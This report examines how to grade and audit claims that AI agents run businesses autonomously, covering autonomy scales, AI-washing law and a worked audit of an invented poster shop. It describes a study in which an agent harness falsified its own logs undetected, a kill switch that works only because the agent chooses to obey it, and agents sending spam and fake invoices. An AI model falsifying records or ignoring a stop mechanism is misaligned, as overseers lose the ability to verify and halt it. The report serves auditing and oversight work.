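Publicity sometimes emphasises failure. The headline of Bottleneck Labs' test of seven models led with the fake invoices and 2,797 spam emails. According to a notice on the page, the company voided all the invoices at once. Bottleneck Labs reports that the agents lost nearly $3,200 in total, but about $2,800 of that was the cost of running the models, and only about $360 was spent on transactions. The headline of an earlier test put the loss at $447, though the agent had used up only about $100 of its money. Bottleneck Labs presumably counted the cost of the model in that test too. Including that cost is reasonable, but readers are likely to imagine that the agent squandered the whole sum.

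Selective reporting can make agents look worse than they are when funny failures get more coverage than modest successes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI-run shops earn a modest profit and the other 900 fail. If reporters cover five of the profitable shops and 90 of the failures, readers see a success rate of about 5%, when the true rate is 10%.

Publicity can also distort measurements of human input, because an operator who wants an audience has a reason to let through an absurd order that an owner who wants money would cancel. Scientific American reports that Evan Ratliff's HurumoAI supplied a season of his podcast. A season about agents that quietly did their jobs might have found fewer listeners. A venture run for an audience may therefore record few human interventions, which tells us little about how many the same agent would need in a business run for income.

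Some operators have reasons to exaggerate human control instead. They may fear lawsuits over an agent's mistakes, or want to reassure regulators and nervous customers. Skyfall's press release makes both kinds of claim. It invites founders to hand over products that will run "100% autonomously" on Steve, and it also stresses the human owner's control. At Rogue Agents, the account in the AI's name describes a human founder who approves anything that can't easily be undone. That is a sensible rule, but claims of oversight need the same evidence as claims of autonomy. An approval log with times, edits and refusals would be better evidence of the founder's role than a sentence on a website, which could be there to reassure people.

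### What US law does about false AI claims

"AI washing" is the usual name for false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. The United States has no general law against it, so regulators rely on older rules about fraud and deception.

Federal securities law prohibits false statements of material fact in the sale or purchase of securities, including shares in private start-ups. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A half-truth can also break the law. For example, a company that tells investors its agent completes 95% of orders, but leaves out the contractors who correct most of those orders, has probably said something misleading. Saying nothing at all is usually legally safer, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a pure omission does not violate the main rule against misleading statements.

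In March 2024 the SEC settled its first widely noticed AI-washing cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. It found that both had made false claims about their use of AI, and they paid a combined $400,000. The later actions over Presto's order takers and Nate's purchasing staff dealt more directly with hidden human labour.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. It doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, and it expects advertisers to have evidence for factual claims before making them. In September 2024 it announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Others were against sellers who promised buyers a steady income from supposedly AI-powered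 online shops. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational agents to small businesses, over its claims about how much buyers would earn.

The audience for a claim therefore matters as much as its wording. Suppose the owner of Fennel Prints, the invented poster shop, announces that AI ran her shop for a month without her, though she had rewritten half of the AI's emails. If she only sells posters, knowing about the edits would have changed few customers' purchases, and a regulator would probably take no interest. If she uses the claim to sell a $500 course on shops that run themselves, buyers need to know about her edits. If she uses it to sell shares, securities law also applies.

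These rules don't cover much of the distortion in this field. A slogan like "Your AI co-founder that never sleeps" is too vague to prove false. A research group that describes an experiment on its website may be selling nothing to the people it misleads. A newspaper doesn't commit securities fraud by printing a founder's figures in a flattering profile. An operator who runs 20 ventures and talks only about the best one may also be acting legally, although FTC guidance tells advertisers who feature an unusually successful customer to disclose what buyers can generally expect. No general rule requires a company to count human interventions or disclose what share of its work people do.

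Enforcement is also slow. Prosecutors charged Nate's founder more than two years after the company closed. A lack of regulatory action against a venture is therefore almost no evidence that its claims are true, especially if the venture is only a few months old.

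## Scales for grading autonomy

US law does not specify how much human work a business can use and still call itself autonomous. Researchers have published more than a dozen scales for grading machine autonomy, but most grade one task or one agent. A business combines many tasks, so a scale that works well for a robot arm can work badly for a shop.

### From undersea robots to cars

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced the scale from which most later ones derive. Its ten levels describe different ways to divide a single decision between a person and a computer.

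| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything |
| 2–4 | The computer lists options, recommends one or selects an action, and the person decides whether to carry it out |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person stops it in time |
| 7–9 | The computer acts, then tells the person always, on request, or when it sees fit |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone |

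These levels suit individual business decisions. Under Skyfall AI's example rules, a $45 refund needs the owner's approval, which is level 5. A $25 refund goes through at once and leaves a record that the owner can look up, which is roughly level 8. The same shop could issue both refunds, so the shop as a whole has no single level on this scale.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with part of this problem in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by asking which functions of a system to automate and how far. They described four functions that can each have a different level of automation, namely gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. When the agent at Fennel Prints, the invented poster shop, finds suppliers, compares them and places the order, but the owner picks the supplier, only the function of choosing an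 action has a low level of automation.

The best-known autonomy scale is for cars and runs from level 0 to level 5. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the current standard. At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering and speed while the driver supervises. At level 3, it drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without a person's help, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere a human could.

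According to Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, the car levels describe features in vehicles rather than the vehicles themselves, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. The American standards institute, ANSI (2018), explains in a guide it has since updated that the driving task in the standard excludes strategic effort, such as deciding where to go. A passenger in a level 5 car can therefore choose every destination. A promoter who calls a shop "Level 5" by analogy could likewise ignore the owner's choice of what to sell, which may determine most of the profit.

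Two other ideas from the standard carry over to business better. One is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a feature is meant to work. An agent that prices twelve posters without help may need help when the shop starts selling frames, so a claim about its pricing should name the products. The other is the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving, which SAE Update (2021) lists among the latest changes to the standard. A shop owner who tells the agent which supplier is reliable is assisting, while one who places the order herself is driving.

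### Levels named for the user's role

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. They illustrate all five levels with one research agent, changing only its design and keeping the model, tools and request the same. The last column below applies their levels to a poster shop that is running out of paper.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | Ordering paper |
|---|---|---|---|
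| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The owner asks for a price comparison, then orders |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time | The agent drafts a list, the owner edits it, and each orders some items |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences, and the user requests changes | The agent asks which finish customers prefer, then orders |
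| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent | The agent picks the paper and asks the owner to confirm a large order |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch | The owner finds the order in the log |

Other researchers have used these levels. For instance, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to help sort a company's agents by risk.

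These scales are harder to apply to a business, because it is often unclear who the user is. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which deals with AI in workplaces, notes that the person interacting with an AI may not be the one who chose its autonomy, benefits from it or answers for it. At Andon Market, the agent's level could depend on whether the user is taken to be a customer who asks it for a price, an attendant who receives a schedule from it or a founder who approves a large purchase.

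Most AI-run businesses would also be at level 4. Their owners can usually change the prompt or refuse a payment, which rules out level 5, and their agents do too much alone for level 3. Level 4 would then include both a business whose owner supplies one password a year and one whose owner approves 50 purchases a day.

### Certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that developers obtain autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

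Such a certificate would set a maximum for an agent's autonomy, which is useful to a regulator who worries about agents acting alone. Promoters of AI-run businesses claim that their agent has at least a certain level of autonomy. The certificate would not support that claim, because a shop could hold one for level 4 while its owner did nearly everything herself.

Frequent changes would also be a problem. Andon Market and Anthropic's office shop would both have needed new certificates within months, because people kept changing the shops' models or prompts.

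Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and it is at level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a person adds approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it passes. This measures how much help the agent needs, which can differ from how much it gets. For example, the owner of an agent that passes alone may still rewrite its emails because she prefers her own style. An agent could also test at level 5 when its user can take over at any moment, although the definition of level 5 excludes that.

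### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues grade an agent by inspecting the software that controls it, without running the agent. They rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy: the actions the agent can take, the environment it can reach, how freely its parts interact, how often it consults a person, and how well people can observe it. In AutoGen, a popular toolkit for building agents, for example, a single setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when about to finish, or never.

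Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Seven got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, meaning their agents mostly ran without consulting anyone. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools, which are hard to assess.

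Inspecting code could expose some false claims with little effort. If an operator says that nobody approves purchases, but the code makes the agent wait for approval before each one, the code casts doubt on the claim. Code is much weaker evidence that people are absent. The setting at Fennel Prints could be "never" while the owner rewrites messages in her own mail program, and the code would not show that the brother prints the posters. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses behaviour that appears only in real use, how an agent adjusts to its users, and the effects of its actions over time.

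An application without logs scores as more autonomous, because people can't see what it is doing. This rule is awkward for judging a business, since an operator could raise a shop's grade by deleting its records, which would also destroy the evidence for that grade.

### One shop on several scales

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, treats autonomy as one of five dimensions of an agent, alongside interaction with its environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. It sets out four autonomy scales, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Morris and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and the OECD.

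In finance, *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) scores an agent's "degree of autonomy" from 1 to 5. At level 1, a person approves every action. At level 2, actions go ahead after a timeout unless someone intervenes. At level 3, a person reviews the logs daily. At level 4, people see only exceptions, and at level 5, nobody reviews individual actions.

Suppose that the owner of Fennel Prints must approve purchases above $100 and that the agent handles most other decisions alone. The scales then give these results:

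| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3 of 5 | The agent does most tasks but needs a person for critical decisions |
| Morris and colleagues | 4 of 5 | The AI leads, and people guide it or do parts of the work |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 of 5 | The user is an approver |
| OECD, large purchases | 2 of 4 | The agent proceeds only if a person agrees |
| OECD, small purchases | 4 of 4 | The agent acts without human involvement |
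| Narayanan and Nagaraj | 4 of 5 | People see the exceptions, and routine actions go unreviewed |

Anyone who reads that a venture has reached "level 3" needs to know which scale the writer used. The level names also conflict. "Consultant" is the AI's role at the second level of Morris and colleagues' scale, but the user's role at the third level of Feng and colleagues' scale.

A scale by Mirsky conflicts with Feng's more seriously, because it ranks an agent higher for asking for help at the right moment, while Feng's ranks an agent that has to ask below one that never does. Mirsky's scale runs from 0 to 5, and an agent reaches level 3 only if it can recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places a group of running agents at level 2 on this scale. They sent email and managed files by themselves but couldn't reliably tell when to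 defer to their owners. A post in the name of Luna, the agent at Andon Market, describes referring doubts about strategy to a board, which would count in Luna's favour on Mirsky's scale but keep it from the top of Feng's.

Narayanan and Nagaraj's score also shows how easily a measure of risk can pass for a measure of autonomy. They combine the degree of autonomy with an impact score from 1 to 10 and a tool score, capped at 20, that depends on the number and severity of the agent's tools:

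risk = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tools.

The maximum score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the top risk tier, and those below 15.2 are in the bottom one. A fully autonomous agent in a small poster shop, with an impact of 3 and a tool score of 10, scores 0.6 × 3 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 13, which puts it in the bottom tier. A bank's agent with an impact of 10 and the same tool score gets 22, which puts it one tier higher, even if a person reviews its logs every day. That may be a sensible way to allocate a bank's supervisors, but the total is little help in telling whether a person or an agent runs the shop.

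### Grading a whole firm

Bohnsack and de Wet are unusual in grading firms rather than agents. Their scale has four stages, starting with an ordinary firm. In the second stage, AI supports human decisions. In the third, AI leads operations while people supervise and step in selectively. In the last, the "autonomous business model", AI agents carry out the firm's core work with minimal ongoing human intervention and keep learning and adapting.

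Swan AI, their main case, doesn't fit neatly into one stage. Its agents find prospective buyers for clients, write to them and book meetings, and the clients' salespeople then close the deals. Swan's staff develop the software, check its quality and win new clients. The way Swan delivers its service is therefore close to the fourth stage, while its own selling seems closer to the second. Bohnsack and de Wet call the business model "almost" autonomous, but they give no number for "minimal" intervention that others could check. Their requirement of continuous learning would also exclude a vending business that ran untouched for a year on fixed rules.

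### An autonomy profile

A single autonomy level for a whole business hides the differences that matter most. An agent may set prices unsupervised, need approval for every purchase, and be legally unable to sign the lease. An autonomy profile grades each function separately. The version below was built for this report from the published scales. It is not an established standard, and nobody has yet tested how consistently different people would apply it.

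| Grade | What happens during the stated period | Closest published levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People decide and act | Sheridan and Verplank 1 |
| 1 | The agent advises or drafts, and a person decides and acts | Sheridan and Verplank 2–4 |
| 2 | The agent acts after a person approves | Sheridan and Verplank 5; OECD 2 |
| 3 | The agent handles routine cases, and people handle exceptions or correct mistakes | Feng and colleagues 4; Narayanan and Nagaraj 4 |
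| 4 | The agent acts, and no person takes part | OECD 4 |

If the owner approves everything without reading it, the function gets a 3 instead of a 2, in line with how Hsu and colleagues treat reflexive approval in banks. If large and small cases would get different grades, the function gets the lower one, and a note gives the limit. A function that nobody has described is graded "unknown", not 0. The grade does not reflect how hard an action is to undo because, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues, that depends on the action and not on who authorised it.

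### Grading the evidence separately

Each grade needs a second mark for how well the evidence supports it. Hsu and colleagues have a useful model for this. A bank first asserts a profile of its agent from its own documents, then tests the agent itself, and finally has a qualified outsider run the same tests. The profile has the same format throughout, and only the quality of the evidence changes. For an AI-run business, four tiers are practical:

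| Evidence tier | Support for the claim | Who chooses what outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| D | Operator's word | The operator |
| C | Published logs | The operator, though readers can look for contradictions |
| B | Records open to outsiders | The outsider, who can also compare them with invoices or bank statements |
| A | Independent audit | An auditor with no stake in the venture, who tests the claim and signs the result |

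The statement by Andon Labs' founder that Luna "has full autonomy" apart from the lease is tier D. Running Unattended's reports on its agent Tally are tier C. AI Village's searchable transcripts come close to tier B, since readers can choose which conversations to check.

The tiers have letters to discourage anyone from combining them with the grades. If the tiers ran from 1 to 4 and someone multiplied the two marks, a fully autonomous function backed only by the operator's word (4 × 1) would get the same score as a function in which the agent merely gives advice, backed by an audit (1 × 4).

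Separate marks also help to deal with operators' incentives. Hsu and colleagues warn that institutions will lean toward classifications that suit them. For a bank, that usually means claiming more human control than it has, while an AI-run business gains publicity by claiming less. A rule that raises the grade when approvals become careless puts pressure on a bank to review properly, but it could reward a promoter for approving decisions without reading them. The grade would still be accurate, but a high grade is not a sign of merit, and a 4 from a promoter needs better evidence than a 1.

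### Three grades for one venture

Here is a profile of Fennel Prints for October, when the shop took in $30,000. The last column gives the money handled in each function. For pricing, this is the value of sales at the agent's prices, and for the other functions it is money paid out.

| Function | What happened | Autonomy | Evidence | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The agent suggested new products, and the owner decided to keep to posters | 1 | D | $0 |
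| Pricing | The agent set every price | 4 | C | $30,000 |
| Purchasing | The owner approved purchases above $100 | 2 | B | $20,000 |
| Customers | The agent answered the mail, and the owner corrected ten replies | 3 | D | $1,000 |
| Staff | The owner arranged her brother's hours and pay | 0 | D | $1,600 |
| Finance | The agent prepared the accounts, and the owner paid the tax and herself | 1 | D | $5,000 |
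| Legal acts | The owner signed the company's annual filing | 0 | B | $0 |
| Physical work | The brother printed, packed and posted the orders | 0 | D | $2,400 |

The plain average of the autonomy grades is

(1 + 4 + 2 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 8 = 1.4.

Weighting each grade by money gives

(4 × $30,000 + 2 × $20,000 + 3 × $1,000 + 1 × $5,000) ÷ $60,000 = 2.8.

The lowest grade is 0. Depending on how it is graded, the same month at the same shop can be rated mostly human, mostly autonomous or not autonomous at all.

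An operator can manipulate the plain average by choosing the rows. If the owner splits pricing into separate rows for posters, gift cards, postage and discounts, and the agent sets all four, the average rises from 1.4 to 2.1 although nothing in the shop has changed. The average also assumes that every step between grades is the same size. An expert involved in the SAE standard rejected labels such as "Level 2-Plus" for cars, telling Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), "There are no in-betweens!" Similarly, a grade of 1.4 doesn't correspond to anything the agent at Fennel Prints does.

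An investor will probably find the money-weighted grade most useful, because it reflects how much of the cash flow depends on human decisions. But its definition has to be fixed beforehand. If only money paid out counts, the $30,000 in sales is excluded and the grade falls from 2.8 to 1.6. Neither version gives any weight to strategy or legal acts, though a bad decision in one of these areas could close the shop. The investor should also look at functions graded 0 whose work grows with sales. The brother worked 80 hours in October, and if orders doubled, someone would have to work about 160.

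A regulator checking an advertisement that says a shop "runs without people" should use the lowest grade, since a single 0 disproves the claim. The regulator should first exclude legal acts, because they get a 0 in every lawful business. A regulator worried about harm needs the highest grade, which shows where nobody would catch a mistake. At Fennel Prints, that is the 4 for pricing.

A researcher should keep the whole profile. The plain average can roughly track one venture over time if the rows stay the same, but comparing two ventures by their averages would hide whether they differ in pricing or in packing boxes.

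Using the lowest mark as the overall grade for evidence makes sense for everyone. Hsu and colleagues set a bank's headline level of assurance this way, so that strong evidence on one point can't make up for weak evidence on another. Fennel Prints would get a D overall, but a reader could still see that its purchasing records are open to inspection.

### Design choice or observed fact

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something that developers choose. This makes sense because developers can decide whether the software allows a user to step in, even though they can't control whether the user does. A design also covers situations that haven't come up yet.

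*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, gives an agent one level for what it can do and another for what the company allows, each from 1 to 5. The capability level is the upper limit for the permitted level, which the company chooses according to the risk, how easily people can reverse the agent's actions and who is accountable.

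What a system can do or is allowed to do doesn't show how autonomously it ran. Fennel Prints had the same design in May and June, but its owner stepped in only in June. Hsu and colleagues side with grading observed behavior, since they let approval logs override the software's settings. *Agents of Chaos* also grades agents by how they behaved.

For a claim about a past period, the observed facts should decide the grade. The main objection is that these facts depend partly on luck, because an agent that met no difficult customers in May may have needed no help. That is a good reason to record the length of the period, what went wrong during it, and the agent's design alongside the grade. A prediction, such as an operator's claim that a shop "can run itself", has to rely more on the design and the agent's abilities, because a month with few problems is weak evidence of how the shop will run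 next year.

### Whether physical work should count

It seems unfair to lower an agent's autonomy grade because people do physical work for the business. A self-driving car can reach level 5, full automation, even though people wash and repair it. Counting physical work also makes the grade depend on the type of business. The same agent would score higher selling software than selling coffee, even if its decisions were no better.

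On the other hand, customers and investors who hear that a business runs itself may reasonably take the claim to cover the work its staff do. Physical work can also be done without people. Bohnsack and de Wet imagine a "lights-out factory" that takes orders and makes goods without human labour. A scale that ignored physical work couldn't distinguish that factory from a workshop with fifty employees.

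The row for physical work must count toward any summary grade if the operator says that the business needs no people. If the operator says that AI makes the decisions, the row should appear in the profile but not count toward the grade. At Fennel Prints, leaving it out raises the plain average only from 1.4 to 1.6, so whether to include it matters less there than the choice between averaging and weighting.

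Judgment that workers supply along with their labour should count under either claim. For example, the Stockholm baristas' objection to putting eggs in the oven belongs in the purchasing row, where it lowers the grade from 4 to 3. Making the coffee belongs under physical work.

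## Auditing one venture from start to finish

Fennel Prints, the invented poster shop, advertises on its website that "AI runs this shop". Its owner has asked an outside auditor to check whether this was true in November. The auditor puts the exact claim in writing, lists the records, checks them against one another, samples the decisions, tests the shop without its owner and then grades it.

### Fixing the claim

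"AI runs this shop" can't fail a test, because it names no period, no decisions and no permitted human acts. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a rule from financial auditing. Before anyone reads the records, the parties must settle which policy the claim concerns, which actions and dates it covers, which records would decide it and who writes them, and how to reach a verdict. The owner and the auditor agree on this wording:

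In November, the agent chose every price, purchase, refund and customer reply. The owner took part in these decisions only by approving or rejecting purchases above $100.

They also adopt Zhao's three verdicts. The claim is "contradicted" if a person played an undeclared part in even one decision. It is "supported" only if the records capture every decision and all of them conform. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record. Because the rule is fixed in advance, the owner can't argue afterwards that phoning a supplier doesn't count as a decision.

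The brother's printing and packing can't contradict this claim, which covers only decisions.

### Six records and who writes them

| Record | Who writes it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and card ledger | The bank | Payments the agent did not make, and agent payments that failed |
| Payroll and contractor invoices | The people who were paid | Paid work by anyone besides the agent |
| Agent log | The shop's own harness | What the agent did, and when |
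| Staff messages | The owner and her brother | Rescues and advice |
| Versions of the prompt and saved notes | Software that dates each edit | Instructions added during the month |
| Account logins | The mail, shop and bank services | People using the agent's accounts |

The agent log is the most detailed of these records and the least independent. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. They then made one harness falsify its own log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced.

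The falsified log used a hash chain to make tampering evident. Each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before, so a change to an old entry stops the later fingerprints from matching. The chain passed inspection in all 28 runs because nobody had altered the entries after the harness wrote them.

Reading a log carefully isn't a reliable way to find alterations either. Dai and colleagues had three people check each record, and the majority identified only 37% of the altered ones. Comparing the log with a second record kept outside the harness worked much better. In one set of runs, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, had left tool calls out of its saved records in 19 of 28 runs, a fault nobody had planted.

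That second record covered messages between the harness and the model, so it would not have shown a shop owner phoning a supplier. Auditing a business also requires records kept by other outside parties, such as its bank and its mail service.

Zhao gives a short proof that an audit needs records written by someone outside the business. For any month in which the claim is true, there could be another that is identical except for one human intervention that the shop's software doesn't record. The shop's own records would be the same in both months, so an auditor who reads only those can never properly call the claim supported. Bank records solve this problem for payments but not for a phone call that leads to no payment, so an audit can't fully support a claim that nobody influenced the business in any way.

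A hash chain is still useful against an owner who edits the log later, but she could rewrite the whole log and compute new fingerprints unless someone else holds an earlier one. The system described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore posts a fingerprint to a public blockchain after every 100 events, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. Fennel Prints' agent takes about 10,000 actions a month, which would cost 23 cents. For a small shop, emailing the latest fingerprint to the auditor every night would probably be enough. *Agent Flight Recorder* states that completeness is not one of its goals, because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

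### Matching the records

The auditor checks each payment in the agent log against the bank ledger to see whether it took place, then checks the ledger against the log to find any payments the log left out.

The bank ledger shows a $1,260 credit on November 16 from the company that supplies mailing tubes. The agent log contains a November 9 order for 1,500 tubes, costing $1,400 and approved by the owner, but no complaint, return or refund request. A person could have stepped in, or the supplier might have corrected its own invoice, so the auditor reads the staff messages from those days. On November 10 the owner wrote to her brother that the agent had ordered ten times as many tubes as needed and that she had phoned the supplier to send 1,350 back. Her phone call was a rescue, which contradicts the claim.

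The bank also has a separate confirmation that the owner approved the tubes, naming the supplier and the amount. It proves that she accepted the purchase, though she evidently hadn't noticed the quantity.

Three more mismatches turn up:

| Mismatch | What other records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The bank ledger has a $100 payment to a freelancer whom the agent never hired | Her invoice is for five hours of comparing paper and frame suppliers. The next day the owner added two of the quotes to the agent's notes, and a day later the agent proposed both orders, worth $6,000 | The owner chose two purchases |
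| The agent log has a $38 refund that is missing from the bank ledger | The payment failed, and an email from the customer thanks the owner for sending the money herself | The owner rescued the agent |
| The mail service's sent folder has nine replies that are missing from the agent log | The agent and the owner's phone were both signed in to the same account | Undecidable |

In the agent log, the paper and frames look like the agent's own idea. Only the edit history of the agent's notes shows where the idea came from. The nine replies will stay unexplained, but the owner can prevent the same problem in future by giving the agent its own login.

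### Sampling decisions and dollars

Matching finds human input that makes two records disagree. It can miss an email that the owner dictated and the agent sent, so the auditor also needs to examine some decisions one by one. The agent log lists 4,000 decisions for November: 3,480 replies to customers, 250 price changes, 210 purchases and 60 refunds. The auditor picks 300 at random, checks each against the messages, the notes and the bank ledger, and finds no undisclosed human input.

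If a share *p* of all the decisions involved undisclosed human input, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true share is at most about 1%, or 40 decisions. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this upper bound. If one of the 300 had shown human input, the bound would have been about 1.6%.

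The 1% bound assumes that the auditor recognises human input whenever the sample contains it. If the auditor notices only half the cases, the bound doubles to 2%. The bound also assumes that the list of decisions is complete. If the owner answered 200 customers from her phone and the log omitted those replies, no sample from the log could include them. The auditor should therefore sample replies from the mail service's sent folder and payments from the bank ledger.

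The bound applies to the whole list, and the bound for any one type of decision is much looser. A random sample of 300 contains only about 19 price changes, and even if the auditor finds nothing wrong with those 19, the upper bound for pricing is about 15%. The shop's sales platform records which login made each price change, so the auditor checks all 250.

A bound on the number of decisions also counts a $4,200 paper order the same as a two-line email. Matching has already found undisclosed human input in four logged decisions: the purchases of paper, frames and tubes, and the $38 refund. These are 0.1% of the 4,000 decisions, so the 1% bound was correct, and a random sample of 300 would miss all four about 73% of the time. But they account for $7,438 of the $24,000 in purchases and refunds, or 31%.

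Sampling by value deals with this. The auditor lists the purchases and refunds in order, numbers the dollars from 1 to 24,000, picks a random starting point in the first 240 and selects every 240th dollar from there. The auditor then checks each decision that contains a selected dollar. Any decision worth $240 or more is certain to be included, while a $24 refund has a 10% chance. Twelve purchases cost more than $240 each and $15,000 in total, so the 100 selected dollars fall in only about 50 different decisions, including the paper, the frames and the tubes. If none of the 50 had involved undisclosed human input, the auditor could have said with 95% confidence that such input affected no more than about 3% of the money.

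The auditor still needs the random sample, because sampling by value leaves out replies to customers, which have no price.

### The withdrawal test

The November records show what people did, but not what would have happened without them. The tubes might have seriously hurt the business that month, or they might only have taken up storage space. In a withdrawal test, people do only the tasks on a declared list for a set period, and the auditor observes which parts of the business keep running.

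The test should be long enough for something to go wrong. The owner rescued the agent twice in November, or about once every 15 days. If such problems occur at random, the chance of seeing none in *t* days is e^(−*t*/15). The auditor sets the test at 45 days, when that chance falls to 5%. This also covers two rounds of monthly bills and at least one paper order, since the shop buys paper about every three weeks.

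The declared list allows the brother to print, pack and post orders and to tell the agent what is on the shelves, but he may not suggest what to buy. The owner may sign legal documents and pay tax, but she may not approve purchases, edit the notes or answer the agent's questions. A prepaid card with $3,000 on it replaces her approvals.

The auditor, rather than the owner, applies the stopping rule, which ends the test at once if anyone is in danger, the agent is about to break the law, or the shop owes customers more than $1,000 in overdue refunds. The means of stopping must work without the agent's cooperation. Running Unattended, the public venture run by an agent called Tally, described its kill switch as a file named STOP that works in the cloud only because Tally chooses to obey it. The limits Tally could not ignore were a prepaid card and narrow access rights. According to the same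 log, a dead session can't report that it has stopped, so the auditor checks the shop every day and places a small order each week.

An owner who wants a good result could cheat by making decisions before the audit. She could buy three months of paper, schedule all the advertising and write answers to every likely complaint, leaving the agent little to decide. To prevent this, the auditor picks the starting day at random, gives one day's notice, and compares the stock and the notes with their usual levels. If the business normally keeps three weeks of paper, nine weeks would be suspicious.

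She could also postpone problems, such as by asking a supplier to hold a disputed invoice until the test is over. The auditor compares unpaid bills and open complaints on the first and last days, and checks the following month for a sudden increase in repairs. The login records help show whether she worked secretly during the test.

At Fennel Prints the test lasts 31 days. On day 24 a supplier stops making the paper used for the best-selling poster. The agent keeps selling the poster and reordering the paper. By day 31 the business owes 34 customers $30 each, a total of $1,020, and the auditor ends the test. The agent has changed prices and answered its mail without help, but it has failed at purchasing, the function where the owner had quietly done the most work in November.

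Even if the shop had passed by running for 45 days without a rescue, it could still have needed one as often as every 15 days on average. The owner would need a longer test to claim that rescues are rarer than that.

### Registering the test in advance

An owner could also run the test several times and publish only a lucky success. Advance registration prevents this if she registers every attempt. Before the test, she gives the auditor a dated document with the claim, the period, the declared list, the stopping rule and the measure of success. For Fennel Prints, success means the shop is still trading on day 45 and at least 95% of orders arrived correct and within ten days. She also agrees to let the auditor publish the result, whatever it is. If she wants to keep the plan private until the end, she can publish only a cryptographic hash of the document, which will reveal any later change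 to the text.

Dai and colleagues worked this way in their study of agent records. They registered 59 predictions for their later experiments. 45 held as written, and they also report the 14 that failed. Without the register, nobody outside the project could have known how many failures to look for. The list of registered tests has to be public, because a private one would not expose an owner who starts twenty shops and mentions only one.

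### What laws, standards and contests require

No general rule in 2026 requires a shop like Fennel Prints to register a claim or keep tamper-evident logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, starting on December 2, 2027 for some uses and August 2, 2028 for others. An agent that sells posters is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that chooses job applicants, as the Stockholm café's agent reportedly did, may well, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

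Several technical drafts go further. A September 2026 working-group draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, states that an agent's audit records must be tamper-evident. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with a hash chain. Under *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an independent custodian would hold a numbered record of every payment, contract and similar act. A gap in the numbers would reveal a deleted record, but not an act that the operator's software never submitted. Emirdag's draft expired on October 15, and none of these documents creates a legal duty.

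The Build with Gemini XPRIZE, a $2 million contest backed by Google, required evidence about who did the work. XPRIZE (2026) announced in May that teams had until August 17 to start a business with real users and revenue. Judges gave equal weight to business viability, "AI-native operations" and impact in the chosen category. According to the requirements reproduced by Startup Networks, entrants had to explain in writing what people and the AI each did. They also had to submit a three-minute video, their code, proof of revenue, expenses, evidence such as agent logs, and customers' contact details.

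The fixed dates stopped entrants from choosing their best three months, and the contact details gave the judges an outside source. But entrants could choose which logs to send. The list included "Anything that strengthens the case that AI is running in production continuously" but did not mention a complete log, a count of interventions, tamper-evident records or a claim registered in advance.

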